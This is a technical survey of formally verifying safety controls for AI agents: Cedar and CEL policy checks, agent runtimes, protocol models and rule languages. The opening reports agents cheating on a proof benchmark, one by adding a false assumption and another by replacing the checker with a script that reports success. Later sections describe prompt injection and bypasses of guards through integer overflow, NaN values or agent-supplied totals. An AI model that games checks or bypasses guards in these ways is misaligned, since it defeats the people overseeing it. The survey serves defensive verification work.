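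Some agents also cheated. One added a false assumption, from which any statement can be proved. Another used a lemma without proving it, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that reported success. The benchmark therefore keeps the specification read-only, checks every lemma that a proof uses, and grades the result with a clean copy of the tools. A company that accepts proofs from AI agents would need similar precautions.

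In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) instead translate TLA+ specifications into Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One reason they give is that TLAPS supports liveness proofs too poorly. Cheng and colleagues reject the stronger claim that TLAPS can't prove arbitrary temporal properties, and their agents proved liveness properties in it. The other reason is the gap between specification and program that *Token Budgets* acknowledges, which can widen when the program changes and the specification doesn't. In Verus, the specification and the code can be in the same language, so a proof could connect them. Strelbytska and colleagues have so far proved properties only of the translated specifications, and leave the connection to running code for later work.

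## Access policies for AI agents checked by SMT in Cedar and CEL

A TLA+ proof covers a specification that programmers still have to turn into code. Access policies for AI agents mostly avoid this step because the software that guards an agent's tools applies the policy directly. An SMT solver can therefore check the same text that the software uses to decide real requests. Amazon offers such checks for its policy language Cedar, and Google offers them for its Common Expression Language (CEL).

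### How AgentCore judges a tool call

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running AI agents. The language model in an agent can only request a tool call, such as a refund, which other software carries out. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against a set of Cedar policies. AWS treats the model as untrusted because malicious text in an email or a tool's reply can manipulate it. The policies still apply to a manipulated model, as long as every call passes through the gateway.

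Each Cedar policy permits or forbids certain requests. The gateway allows a request if at least one "permit" applies to it and no "forbid" does, regardless of the order of the policies. It refuses any request that no policy covers, so a gap like the one at *r* = 0.5 in the spending rule would block a payment instead of releasing it. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the policies never allow.

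The following pair, adapted from AWS's examples, permits refunds below 500 dollars and forbids them for orders more than 90 days old:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.orderAge > 90 };
```

### The questions a solver answers

Write *a* for the amount and *d* for the age of the order in days. The two policies together allow a refund exactly when this formula is true:

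Old(*a*, *d*): *a* < 500 ∧ ¬(*d* > 90)

Suppose an administrator raises the limit to 600 dollars and shortens the period to 60 days. The new formula is *a* < 600 ∧ ¬(*d* > 60). The solver checks whether the new policies allow anything that the old ones refused by looking for a solution of New ∧ ¬Old, and finds one, such as a refund of 500 dollars on a new order. The opposite query, Old ∧ ¬New, also has a solution, such as 100 dollars after 75 days, so the edit loosened the policies in one respect and tightened them in another.

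Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes five analyses from a Cedar service at AWS. If *P* and *Q* are the formulas for two sets of policies, the solver receives the following queries, and "unsat" means yes:

| Question | Query |
|---|---|
| Does *P* refuse every request? | *P* |
| Does *P* allow every request? | ¬*P* |
| Does *Q* allow everything that *P* allows? | *P* ∧ ¬*Q* |
| Do *P* and *Q* agree on every request? | (*P* ∧ ¬*Q*) ∨ (*Q* ∧ ¬*P*) |
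| Do *P* and *Q* never allow the same request? | *P* ∧ *Q* |

The first query finds policies that can never apply. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". In another example, the error appears only when the policies are checked together. One policy permits refunds below 100 dollars for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds below 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. The first policy can apply on its own, but the second always overrides it, so gold customers get no refunds. AgentCore runs these checks when someone attaches policies to a gateway, and rejects the policies if it finds such an error.

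The third query is useful for edits that look stricter than they are. In an AWS example, a policy permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An edit adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. Limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items now get the discount.

AgentCore can also generate policies from an administrator's description in English. A language model writes the Cedar text, and the solver checks for contradictions and for policies that allow or refuse everything. These checks don't compare the policy with the administrator's intent. If the administrator specifies 500 dollars and the model writes 5,000, the policy is still consistent and passes. Like the spending rule, the refund policies above wrongly allow negative amounts, and the solver will report this only if somebody asks it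 to find an allowed request with *a* ≤ 0.

### Fixed-size numbers

Cedar has 64-bit integers and a decimal type with up to four digits after the point, but no floating-point or real numbers. Torlak's translation turns the integers into bit-vectors and uses no theory of real arithmetic. A proof therefore covers every value that fits the type, which is a weaker guarantee than covering a continuous range of inputs. It still covers every value a deployed policy can encounter, because the gateway computes with the same fixed-size numbers. Unlike the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, it needs no separate argument about rounding.

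Fixed-size numbers can overflow, and in Cedar an overflow is an error. According to Torlak's definition, a policy applies only if its condition evaluates to true, so a "forbid" whose condition causes an error doesn't block the request. Suppose one policy permits all payments and another forbids those where the amount plus the fee exceeds 1,000. An agent requests a payment of 1,000 with a fee of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest signed 64-bit integer. The sum overflows, the "forbid" doesn't apply, and the gateway allows the payment. A solver working over the reals would report that this can't happen, but the bit-vector translation includes errors and would find it. A safer design puts the limit in the "permit", where an error leads to a refusal.

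### What a single request can't show

Cedar policies contain no loops and can't store anything. Identical requests always get the same decision, which AWS counts as an advantage, but this also limits what a policy can express. A sequence of requests passes exactly when the policies allow each request on its own, so a sequence that passes also passes in any other order and with any of its requests repeated.

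A gateway that checks each request separately can't enforce a budget. If it allows one refund of 499 dollars, it allows twenty, for a total of 9,980 dollars. It also can't require a manager to approve before an auditor, because if both requests are in *R*, they pass in either order. An approval meant for one payment also works for a second. A policy may compare dates with the current time, as the 90-day limit does, but it can't use the time to determine whether the agent has already made a payment.

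The usual solution is to add the history to the request. Here the field *spent* contains the total so far:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.spent + context.amount <= 1000
};
```

A solver can prove that every allowed payment keeps *spent* plus the amount at or below 1,000, which is the payment step in the spending rule's budget proof. That proof also requires the total to be correct, which now depends on whoever maintains the field.

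The *spent* field must come from a source the agent can't write to. AWS points out that a customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter, while an order quantity comes from the model's tool call. If *spent* were a tool argument, the agent could send zero every time. A token signed at the start of a session wouldn't work either, because its total would stay the same while the agent spends.

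The record must also be up to date. If the recorded total is 600 and two payments of 400 arrive together, the gateway may approve both before the record changes, bringing the real total to 1,400. Let *s* be the recorded total, *a* the requested amount, and *t* the true total, including payments that the gateway has approved but the bank hasn't completed. The policy guarantees *s* + *a* ≤ 1,000. If *t* ≤ *s* also holds at every decision, then *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000, so the payment stays within the budget. *t* ≤ *s* is an invariant of the system that keeps the record, and proving it requires a model of that system's steps, including crashes and lost messages. Similarly, the system must mark a one-time approval as used before the gateway checks a second request against it.

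### Proving the translation correct

A solver proves something about the formula that a tool has made from a policy. If the tool overlooked the rule about errors in a "forbid", the solver would correctly answer the wrong question. Torlak's SymCert, a set of components for building Cedar analyses, addresses this with proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. For each of the five analyses, the proofs establish two claims, both of which assume that the solver's answers are right:

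- **Soundness.** If the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every well-formed request.
- **Completeness.** If the analysis reports a counterexample, it is a well-formed request that really violates the property.

The central theorem is that a policy and its formula give the same result on the same input. Torlak proves it in two parts. The first part shows that translating a condition and then inserting values always gives the same result as inserting the values and then translating. For example, inserting the amount 73 into the condition *a* < 500 gives "73 < 500", which the translator simplifies to "true". Translating the condition first and then inserting 73 also gives "true". The second part shows that, when every value is known, the translator's result matches Cedar's own evaluation. Given these two parts, the proof of the theorem takes four lines. An earlier attempt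 to prove it directly, in the verification language Dafny, took about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain.

Counterexamples needed a separate proof because Cedar arranges users and resources in groups, which may belong to other groups but may not contain themselves. Stating this rule about every possible group requires a "for all", which can make the solver time out or return "unknown", so the translation states it only for the groups and other items that the policies can look up. The solver may then return a counterexample in which an irrelevant group contains itself. SymCert repairs the counterexample by removing the irrelevant items from every group, and Torlak proves that this doesn't change the policies' decisions.

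The proofs took 505 hours of work. After that, Torlak defined the five analyses and proved them correct in one working day. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

AWS runs a Rust rewrite of the Lean version in production, and developers compare the two every day on random inputs. These tests could miss a difference, so the proofs are evidence that the Rust version is correct, but they don't guarantee it.

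### Checking the solver's answers

The solver itself can also be wrong, and an "unsat" answer contains no values that a user could check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, therefore had Z3 produce certificates, which list the steps behind an "unsat" and the reason for each. AI agents wrote the programs that check the certificates, along with proofs that these checkers never accept a false one. The budget proof shows how simple a step can be. The solver has to refute three constraints:

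- *s* + *a* ≤ 1,000
- *s*′ − *s* − *a* ≤ 0
- −*s*′ < −1,000

The certificate only needs to give a multiplier for each constraint, in this case 1, 1 and 1. The checker adds the constraints and gets 0 < 0, which is impossible. If the solver supplies wrong multipliers, the sum isn't a contradiction and the checker rejects the certificate.

Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 queries that the program verifier Verus generated for 20 pieces of Rust code. The code consisted of the checkers themselves and small examples from the same project, so the result doesn't predict how many queries from other software would pass.

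Comparing solvers with the checkers and other references also exposed wrong answers. Z3 returned "unsat" for the constraints that a set *B* contains only numbers from 0 to 3, includes 0, and has a union with itself of four members, although {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies them. Cedar's queries also use finite sets, though Torlak's measurements used cvc5, not Z3. A fault of this kind could make an analysis report that a policy refuses a request it allows. Philipp's checkers can't yet detect such faults because they accept neither finite sets nor strings.

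A solver can also produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem. SMT-LIB scripts can add an assumption and later withdraw it, but a solver called Sundance ignored the withdrawals. If a script tested *a* > 500, withdrew it and then tested *a* < 500, Sundance would combine the two and correctly prove that they contradict each other. To catch this, Philipp's SMT checkers read the original query themselves and compare the certificate's assumptions with it.

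### Google's verifier for CEL

Google Cloud IAM uses CEL to authorize access to Google's cloud services, according to Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024). Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, uses CEL for rules such as limiting a program to five copies. In August 2026, Google announced a verifier for CEL based on Z3 (*Securing the agentic era*, 2026). One reason was that AI agents now write policies and may fit them to the existing tests without making them correct for other inputs.

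The verifier can compare two expressions, as Cedar's analysis does. In Google's example, an agent simplifies a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production but drops a pair of parentheses. The verifier finds that the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. It can also test whether an expression is always true. For "the port is above 1,024 or at most 80", it returns port 81 as a counterexample.

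The third kind of question is whether an invariant holds. In this tool, an invariant is an assertion about the policy's result under stated assumptions. Google assumes that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses it. The verifier finds a rule that lets privileged software into production without checking either condition. A proof of a repaired policy wouldn't cover how the approval came about, as with the payment flag in the spending rule.

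If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the verifier can't translate, the verdict is "Inconclusive". Google claims that every violation the verifier reports is real. Users can restrict how deeply the verifier examines nested lists, to limit the computation required. Google doesn't say whether a "Verified" result covers lists nested more deeply than that.

The verifier's handling of fractions is also uncertain. CEL's numeric types are double, int and uint, according to the function reference on pkg.go.dev, so fractions have to be doubles, which are 64-bit floating-point numbers. Google's numeric examples all use integers, and the announcement doesn't describe how the verifier represents doubles. The verifier could treat them as real numbers, which would miss rounding, or use Z3's slower floating-point theory.

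NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as 0/0, matters more for safety. In *Stupid is as Stupid Does*, Zucker asked Z3 to prove that a floating-point number is always less than, equal to or greater than another, and Z3 returned NaN as the counterexample. The repaired spending rule pays if *r* < 0.5 and waits for approval if *r* ≥ 0.5. One of these conditions holds for every real number, but in standard floating-point arithmetic both are false for NaN. A scorer that returns NaN would therefore send the request to clause 3, and the system would pay. A CEL policy could have the same gap or stop with an error, depending on how its evaluator compares NaN. A user could test whether the verifier accounts for NaN by asking it to prove that "*r* < 0.5 or *r* ≥ 0.5" is true for every double. If the result is "Verified", the verifier ignores NaN.

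### Checking an agent's record with FormalJudge

Cedar and CEL policies judge a request before it takes effect. FormalJudge, which Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, introduced in February 2026, examines the record of a whole task afterwards. It can therefore check totals and the order of events, but it needs a language model to interpret the record. It works in four steps:

1. A language model divides the user's instructions into small questions of fact.
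2. A program reads the answers that are in structured fields, such as prices. A language model answers the other questions, seeing only the relevant part of the record each time.
3. The system writes the facts and the conditions they must meet in Dafny.
4. Dafny passes the conditions to Z3, and the verdict is "safe" only if all of them hold.

In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel from the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total meets the budget condition, but the date condition fails because the hotel stay starts a day before the flight arrives.

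Zhou and colleagues tested the system on records from seven AI models, with Claude 4.5 Opus as the language model inside the judge. They compared it with the same model judging the record directly, and with a version that could write and run Python checks. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the seven models:

| Benchmark | Model alone | Model with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
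| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour) | 53–72% | 59–72% | 72–84% |
| VitaBench (following a user's constraints) | 59–74% | 62–76% | 64–82% |
| Deceivers (fabricated results) | 61–71% | 70–80% | 90–97% |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three AI models, including Claude 4.5 Opus itself, so the figures don't reveal errors that all three models share.

In another test, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also showed agents the conditions they had failed and let them try again. After three rounds, Claude 4.5 Opus improved from 70.7% to 99.8% on the safety measure, and the much smaller Qwen-7B improved from 30.8% to 49.4%. An agent that sees the conditions can learn to satisfy them without becoming safer in ways the conditions don't cover.

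Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over Python partly to Dafny's ability to prove a property for all inputs. But in a check like the one for the Paris trip, every fact already has a fixed value, so Z3 only evaluates the conditions. A correct Python script would give the same result from the same facts. Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking small, separate questions. Because the proof covers only one record of one run, it gives no guarantee about all reachable states or continuous inputs.

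It also depends on whether the extracted facts are correct. Let *F* be the true facts, *F*′ the extracted ones, and Φ the conditions. Z3 proves Φ(*F*′), while the user wants to know whether Φ(*F*) holds. Suppose the text of the hotel's confirmation mentions an extra 90-dollar charge and the language model misses it. The trip costs 840 dollars, but Z3 still proves that 750 ≤ 800, and the proof doesn't reveal the mistake. The same happens if the first step leaves out one of the user's requirements. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to these two steps.

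Small error rates add up when a verdict depends on many facts. If the model extracts each fact correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of 20 facts right only about 82% of the time, although not every wrong fact changes the verdict.

Zhou and colleagues call the method immune to persuasion because Z3 never receives the agent's explanations. But the language model still reads the record, and a convincing fake file could lead it to extract a false fact. The verdict is more reliable when a program takes the facts from records the agent can't write, such as the bank's own entry for a payment.

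## Antahkarana, an agent runtime checked by listing states

A Cedar or CEL policy judges each request alone, so it can't stop an agent from using one approval twice. Antahkarana, an open-source program for running AI agents, ties each approval to a token that works only once. Its developer, Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, checked this design by listing every reachable state of a small model. Each action goes through four steps:

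1. A scorer rates how risky or unfamiliar the action is.
2. The control ring, Antahkarana's oversight rule, reads the score and the type of action and returns one of four verdicts: allow, notify, soft-block or hard-block.
3. After an "allow" verdict, the ring issues a token for that one action and signs it with a secret key.
4. The effector, the code that sends the payment or deletes the file, acts only if it receives the matching token.

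Malicious text can still lead a language model to request a harmful action, but the model can't make a token because it doesn't have the key.

### A search of 291 states

The model contains time steps called ticks, the verdicts, the tokens, the effector, and a supervisor that can pause or kill an agent. The checker is ordinary program code that finishes in seconds, so it can run automatically whenever the software changes. It found 291 reachable states, and three invariants hold in all of them:

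- An action runs only with a matching, unexpired token that the ring issued in the same tick after an "allow" verdict.
- Once the supervisor has paused or killed an agent, the agent does nothing in any later tick.
- No token works twice.

A finite search suits these invariants because they concern the order of events. All three are safety properties, so a runtime that refuses every action would also satisfy them.

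A table in the paper credits the 291 states to six invariants, but the description of the search names only these three.

### Why a checker should be shown to fail

A search can also report no violation because the checker has a bug or because the property can't fail. If a programmer leaves the supervisor's "kill" and "pause" steps out of the model, the second invariant holds in every state because the supervisor never stops anyone. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites hardware verification at IBM, where typically 20% of formulas passed for trivial reasons in the first runs. Each of these cases pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

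Soni therefore gives each of the three invariants a deliberately broken version of the model, and the checker must find the fault:

| Deliberate fault | Length of the shortest counterexample |
|---|---|
| An action reaches the effector without passing the ring | 4 steps |
| An agent acts after the supervisor has stopped it | 8 steps |
| An agent uses a token twice | 5 steps |

A single fault would not be enough to test all three invariants. If a mistake in the model kept the ring from ever returning "allow", no action would run and all three invariants would pass. The checker could still find the first fault, which needs no verdict, but it couldn't find the third because there would be no token to reuse. Failing to find the third fault would reveal the mistake.

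Other projects use the same idea on a larger scale. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes 32 faulty versions of one program, and the prover had to fail on each of them. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), formal specifications rejected 25,163 of 25,457 altered programs. Some of the other 294 are harmless because they change only a value that the specification deliberately leaves open. *Industrial Strength Formal Using Abstractions* (2016) describes breaking hardware designs by hand to test whether an abstraction hides faults, since most faults that automatic tools insert are too simple to be a good test.

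The checker can find Soni's three faults, but that doesn't show it would find one he didn't think of. He also wrote the runtime, the model and the tests, and he calls this self-grading the fundamental limitation of any safety claim. He plans a public challenge in which outsiders attack the system, but had no results when he published.

### Replaying recorded runs through the model

Soni followed Antahkarana through six further releases and reports that the original invariants held in every one. But searching an unchanged model again must give the same answer even if the code has changed, so the result applies to a new release only if the model still matches the program.

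To detect a mismatch, Soni replays recorded runs of the program through the model. Suppose a programmer adds a feature that retries a payment when the bank's reply gets lost, and a test run produces this record:

| Recorded event | Token 1 in the model before the event | Does the model allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ring allows the payment and issues token 1 | doesn't exist | yes |
| The payment runs with token 1 | unused | yes |
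| The payment runs again with token 1 | used | no |

The automatic tests then fail, and the programmer has to correct either the code or the model. A hasty programmer might change the model so that tokens can be used twice. The replay would then pass, but the search would report a violation of the third invariant.

Let *C* be the set of runs the code can produce, *M* the runs the model allows, and *S* the safe runs. The search shows that *M* ⊆ *S*, within the limits of the model. If *C* ⊆ *M* also holds, then *C* ⊆ *S*, which is what a user wants. Replay checks *C* ⊆ *M* only for recorded runs. *Specula* (2026), a system in which AI agents write TLA+ models from existing code, needs both checks for this reason. When a model rejects a real run, the agents repair the model and may make it allow too much.

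The evidence for Antahkarana is weaker than its size suggests. The model accepted a million runs and rejected a hand-made one that bypassed the ring, but the million runs were synthetic. If the program that generated them follows the same rules as the model, the model will accept them all, whatever the real code does. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) guards against a similar problem. In its tests, one AI agent writes a specification and another writes the program, and the second can pass by calling the first one's definition. The study searches for such calls and removes those cases from its results.

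Replay also depends on how much the program records. Suppose the ring issues two tokens for payment A, and payment B then runs with one of them. If the log records only "token issued, token issued, B ran", one of the tokens could have been for B, so the run looks legal. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) states the general condition that a log passes when 𝒯 ∩ 𝒮 isn't empty, where 𝒯 is the set of all behaviours that fit the log and 𝒮 is the set of all behaviours that the specification allows. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) uses TLC to fill in the missing details. Recording less gives TLC more possibilities to search and can make the verdict less precise.

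Antahkarana also has monitors that check the invariants in the live system, but only on samples. If a monitor checked one event in ten at random, it would miss a single violation nine times out of ten.

### AgentRFC and replay in the other direction

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) start from the model and use it to test the code. They study protocols that AI agents use to call tools or delegate tasks, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). They extract the rules from each protocol's documents, translate them into TLA+, and use TLC to check for violations of 11 security principles. An adapter then turns each step of a counterexample into a real call to the protocol's software.

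For example, one principle is that closing a session must revoke its credentials. If TLC finds a run in which a session opens and closes but the credential stays valid, the adapter can open and close a session on a real server and check the credential there. Zheng and Zhang distinguish several explanations for a counterexample:

- The protocol's documents allow the unsafe behaviour.
- The documents forbid it, but the software does it anyway.
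- The documents are too weak and the software is unsafe as well.
- The documents are ambiguous.
- The model contains an assumption that the documents don't support, so the alarm is false.

The last category matters because a model can be wrong even when TLC has searched it correctly. Unlike Soni's replay, this method can reveal that a model allows something the program never does. It can miss program behaviour that the model leaves out, because TLC never produces a run to test for it.

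Zheng and Zhang check five protocols against 11 principles and report violations in 33 of the 55 combinations. Many of these violations are criticisms of a protocol's design rather than cases where it fails to do what its documents promise. A2A's documents, for instance, set no limits on how an agent may pass on the powers it has received. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on real software and say that these confirmed violations, but they are withholding the full results while the developers deal with them.

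They also joined pairs of protocols through a shared bridge and checked 21 more invariants, 20 of which failed. In one pattern, an action that needs a person's consent under one protocol goes through another protocol that has no consent step. Searching each protocol separately can't find this fault, because neither model contains the bridge.

### The bounds in Pramana and Anumati

Such searches have different scope bounds, and a large number of states doesn't necessarily mean a large scope. Pramana is a format for recording an AI agent's claims, such as a measured value or a quotation, so that an auditor can check them against the source. In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) reports that TLC found no violation in three models with 2,345, 4,601 and 31,617 states. The total of 38,563 adds up separate searches, which don't cover combinations of their settings. TLC also counted states as one if they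 differed only in which of several identical participants did what.

The models contain two claims and limit the audit trail to six entries. That is just enough for both claims to reach a user, since each claim that does leaves three entries, for making, verifying and disclosing it. Kadaboina also tried a model with three claims. TLC ran out of computing capacity after finding more than 166 million states without a violation, so the search doesn't rule out violations in the states it hadn't reached.

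TLC doesn't search beyond a limit of this kind, so it can't report what happens there. *TraceFix* (2026), which uses TLC to check how agents coordinate, turns its limits on message queues into invariants. If a run can exceed a limit, TLC reports a violation, and the designer learns that the limit was too small or that the queue can grow.

One of Pramana's rules says that verification must finish within a stated time. TLC didn't check this rule. The software enforces it while running.

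Anumati, another protocol by the same developer, records whether one agent accepts another's terms of use. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) reports that TLC confirmed seven safety properties and two liveness properties. The paper does not give the number of states, but it states the limits of the search and says that the search does not prove the properties for larger values.

| System | States | Stated limits |
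|---|---|---|
| Antahkarana, token rules | 291 | "small scope" |
| Pramana | 2,345, 4,601 and 31,617 | two claims, six audit entries |
| Anumati | not given | three new versions of the terms, two changes to the calling agent, four recorded decisions per consent |
| AgentRFC | not given | two or three agents, two capabilities |

A limit can matter even more for liveness. One Anumati property is that an agent whose consent has become outdated eventually consents again. If each new version of the terms interrupted an agent still reading the previous one, and new versions kept coming, the agent might never finish. With at most three versions, the interruptions must stop, so TLC could confirm the property even if it were false without the limit.

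Anumati also does not verify some of its inputs. An agent must record whether it has understood each clause, and in the demonstration a language model supplied this answer. TLC can show that the agent never acts without such a record, but it cannot show that the agent understood the clause.

### Risk scores between the grid points

Antahkarana has the same limitation wherever it uses a learned score. Soni checked six invariants about uncertain answers only on sampled inputs, and one about warning signals only on a finite grid. The warnings come from classifiers that look for problems such as manipulation and forbidden content. Under this invariant, a warning may raise the risk score that the ring reads but must never lower it. The grids for this invariant and four others contain 148 points in total, but a score can be any real number from 0 to 1.

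A grid can miss a mistake here. Suppose the code takes the larger of the risk and warning scores, but averages them if they differ by less than 0.05. On a grid in steps of 0.1, the scores are either equal or differ by at least 0.1, so the check passes. But a risk score of 0.62 and a warning score of 0.60 give 0.61, so the warning has lowered the risk.

Soni doesn't give the formula that combines the scores. The following proof is constructed, and it assumes that the ring always reads their maximum. Let *r* be the risk score and *s* the warning. The query asks whether the combined score can be lower than either one:

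```
(declare-const r Real)
(declare-const s Real)
(define-fun combined () Real (ite (>= r s) r s))
(assert (or (< combined r) (< combined s)))
(check-sat)
```

Here `ite` means "if, then, else". There are two cases:

1. If *r* ≥ *s*, the combined score is *r*, which is not below *r* or *s*.
2. If *r* < *s*, the combined score is *s*, which is not below *s* and is above *r*.

The solver returns "unsat", so the claim holds for all real scores. It also holds for any number of warnings, because the ring can add them one at a time and no addition lowers the result. A weak warning may leave the score unchanged. For example, a warning of 0.4 has no effect on a risk of 0.7.

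The second proof concerns a change that Antahkarana made to its own rules. The system may tighten a rule without asking anyone, while a person has to approve any loosening. In Soni's demonstration, it lowered the cutoff for notifications from 0.80 to 0.59 after several near misses. Assume that the ring sends a notification if the score *x* is at least the cutoff but below another number *b*, at which blocking starts. To find a notification that the change removes, the solver looks for values with

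0.80 ≤ *x* < *b* and not (0.59 ≤ *x* < *b*)

The first part makes *x* at least 0.59 and less than *b*, which contradicts the second. The solver returns "unsat", so the change removes no notification for any *x* and *b*. The change adds notifications for scores from 0.59 up to 0.80, or up to *b* if *b* is lower. The proof assumes that *b* and the scorer stay the same. If somebody retrained the scorer at the same time, an action that used to score 0.85 might score 0.40 and lose its notification.

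Rounding doesn't affect either proof, because the computer only compares numbers and returns one of them. NaN does cause a problem, as in the spending rule. If a warning classifier returns NaN, *r* ≥ *s* is false and the combined score becomes NaN. NaN ≥ 0.59 is also false, so an action with a risk of 0.95 would cause no notification.

### Learned scores as unverified inputs

Neither proof shows that the scores are accurate. As with the spending rule, a fraudulent payment with a low score goes through. If no classifier responds to the payment either, the ring issues a valid token, and the payment satisfies all three invariants from the search.

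The evidence about the scorer comes from measurements. The PyPI page for an earlier version, *antahkarana*, reports a test on a public dataset of network traffic. With the ring set to block about 5% of normal traffic, it caught about 95% of the attacks in a family absent from the training data. A company can't infer from this result how well the scorer would rate an agent's payments.

Soni also reports that the whole system blocked all 432 attacks in a test with malicious instructions. If those attacks were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7% (at 95% confidence), but real attackers can keep trying until they find something that works.

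A solver can prove claims about a learned component itself, as with the ACAS Xu networks, but someone must first define the right answer numerically. A near collision could be defined in feet, but nobody has a comparable formula for a fraudulent payment.

For the scorer, Soni plans to use statistical bounds, such as those from conformal prediction. In a simple version, a company collects 99 harmful actions, sorts their scores and sets the cutoff at the fifth lowest. If a new harmful action comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It falls below the cutoff in five of them, so the chance of missing it is 5%. The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker chooses actions for their low scores.

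## CSL-Core, one rule file given to both tools

Soni wrote Antahkarana's finite model separately from the code it describes. CSL-Core, an open-source rule language for AI agents, instead starts from a single file of rules. It sends the file to the SMT solver Z3, and optionally to TLC, and compiles it into a guard that checks the agent's requests. CSL-Core began as part of Chimera, the online-shop agent whose price limits Akarlar checked with TLC. Whether the second tool adds a second guarantee depends on what the model given to TLC contains.

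### What Z3 checks

The introductory example in CSL-Core's documentation restricts deletions. Each request consists of an action, which is READ, WRITE or DELETE, and the user's level, a whole number from 0 to 5. The file contains a single rule:

```
WHEN action == "DELETE"
THEN user_level >= 4
```

Of the 3 × 6 = 18 possible requests, the rule forbids four, the deletions at levels 0 to 3. Before anyone can use the file, Z3 checks it for three kinds of mistake, which CSL-Core's developers call contradictions, unreachable rules and shadowing. The table gives a constructed example of each, with a query that would find it. For all three queries, "unsat" means the file contains a mistake.

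| Mistake | Rule added to the file | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | DELETE requires level 3 or less | a deletion that obeys both rules |
| Unreachable rule | a rule for levels above 5 | a level from 0 to 5 that is above 5 |
| Shadowed rule | DELETE requires level 2 or more | a request that obeys the original rule but breaks the new one |

The first query has to be limited to deletions. If it allowed any type of request, Z3 would return a READ that obeys both rules, and nobody would notice that the rules together forbid every deletion.

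CSL-Core's three checks prove much less than an earlier package page claimed. The page said Z3 proves that policies have "no loopholes". If the author types 1 instead of 4, the file is still consistent and passes. A file with a forgotten rule also passes, because CSL-Core allows whatever no rule forbids. In the developers' example, no rule mentions READ, so the guard allows a READ at level 1. If somebody adds the action PURGE to the list and writes no rule for it, a user at level 0 can purge, whereas Cedar would refuse the request.

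### What the guard enforces

At run time the guard evaluates the rules in ordinary Python, without Z3. It blocks a deletion at level 2 regardless of how the language model arrived at the request. But CSL-Core's syntax specification also allows the modes WARN and LOG instead of BLOCK, so a file can pass every check without blocking any action.

The developers tested the guard with 22 attacks, including role-play, encoding tricks and false tool names. By their own figures, it blocked all 22 and let all 15 legitimate requests through. Four language models given the rules only as instructions blocked between 10 and 19 of the attacks. The test measures enforcement, so the guard would have given the same answers if nobody had run Z3 on the file. The same figures already appear in CSL-Core's documentation from February 2026, before the developers added TLC. The result is also of little use for judging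 attacks that the rules permit. For example, if malicious text persuades a level-5 user's agent to delete the wrong file, the request obeys the rule.

Using one file avoids mismatches between two hand-written versions, but CSL-Core still translates the file into Python, Z3 and TLA+, and the translations could disagree about division. For whole numbers, Z3 computes 7/2 as 3, while Python's ordinary division gives 3.5. Suppose a rule requires that an amount divided by 2 is at most 3. If the translator passed the division sign on unchanged, Z3 would treat an amount of 7 as allowed, but the Python guard would block it. Torlak proved that Cedar's translation preserves the meaning of a policy, but CSL-Core's documentation mentions no comparable proof.

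### Does the model contain real steps?

TLC searches sequences of states, so what it can add depends on the formula that says which state may follow which. For the DELETE rule, the simplest such formula is:

```
Next ==
  /\ action'     \in {"READ", "WRITE", "DELETE"}
  /\ user_level' \in 0..5
```

The values in each request don't depend on those in the previous one, so any request can follow any other and TLC only lists the 18 requests. It would immediately report a violation, such as a deletion at level 0, but this would show only that an agent can request such a deletion.

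A translator could prevent this by admitting only the requests that the guard allows. TLC then finds 14 states, all of which satisfy the rule. But the model already assumes the rule, so its states would satisfy any rule translated this way.

Both are cases of a general fact. Write Init(*s*) for "*s* is a start state", and suppose the step formula has the form *A*(*s*′), with no mention of the state before the step. Then every reachable state satisfies Init or *A*, and every state that satisfies either one is reachable. The reachable-state guarantee for a property *P* becomes

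∀ *s*: Init(*s*) ∨ *A*(*s*) → *P*(*s*)

This formula concerns one state at a time. Z3 can check it without a search, and for real-valued variables too.

To see what real steps would add, suppose that deletions wait in a queue after the guard has allowed them, and that an administrator can change a user's level. The property is that no deletion runs for a user below level 4. TLC would find this run:

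| Step | Deletion | User's level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks to delete, and the guard allows it | waiting | 4 |
| The administrator lowers the user's level | waiting | 2 |
| The deletion runs | done | 2 |

Queries about a single request don't reveal this fault, because the guard's decision was correct when it was made. The fix is to check the level again just before the deletion runs.

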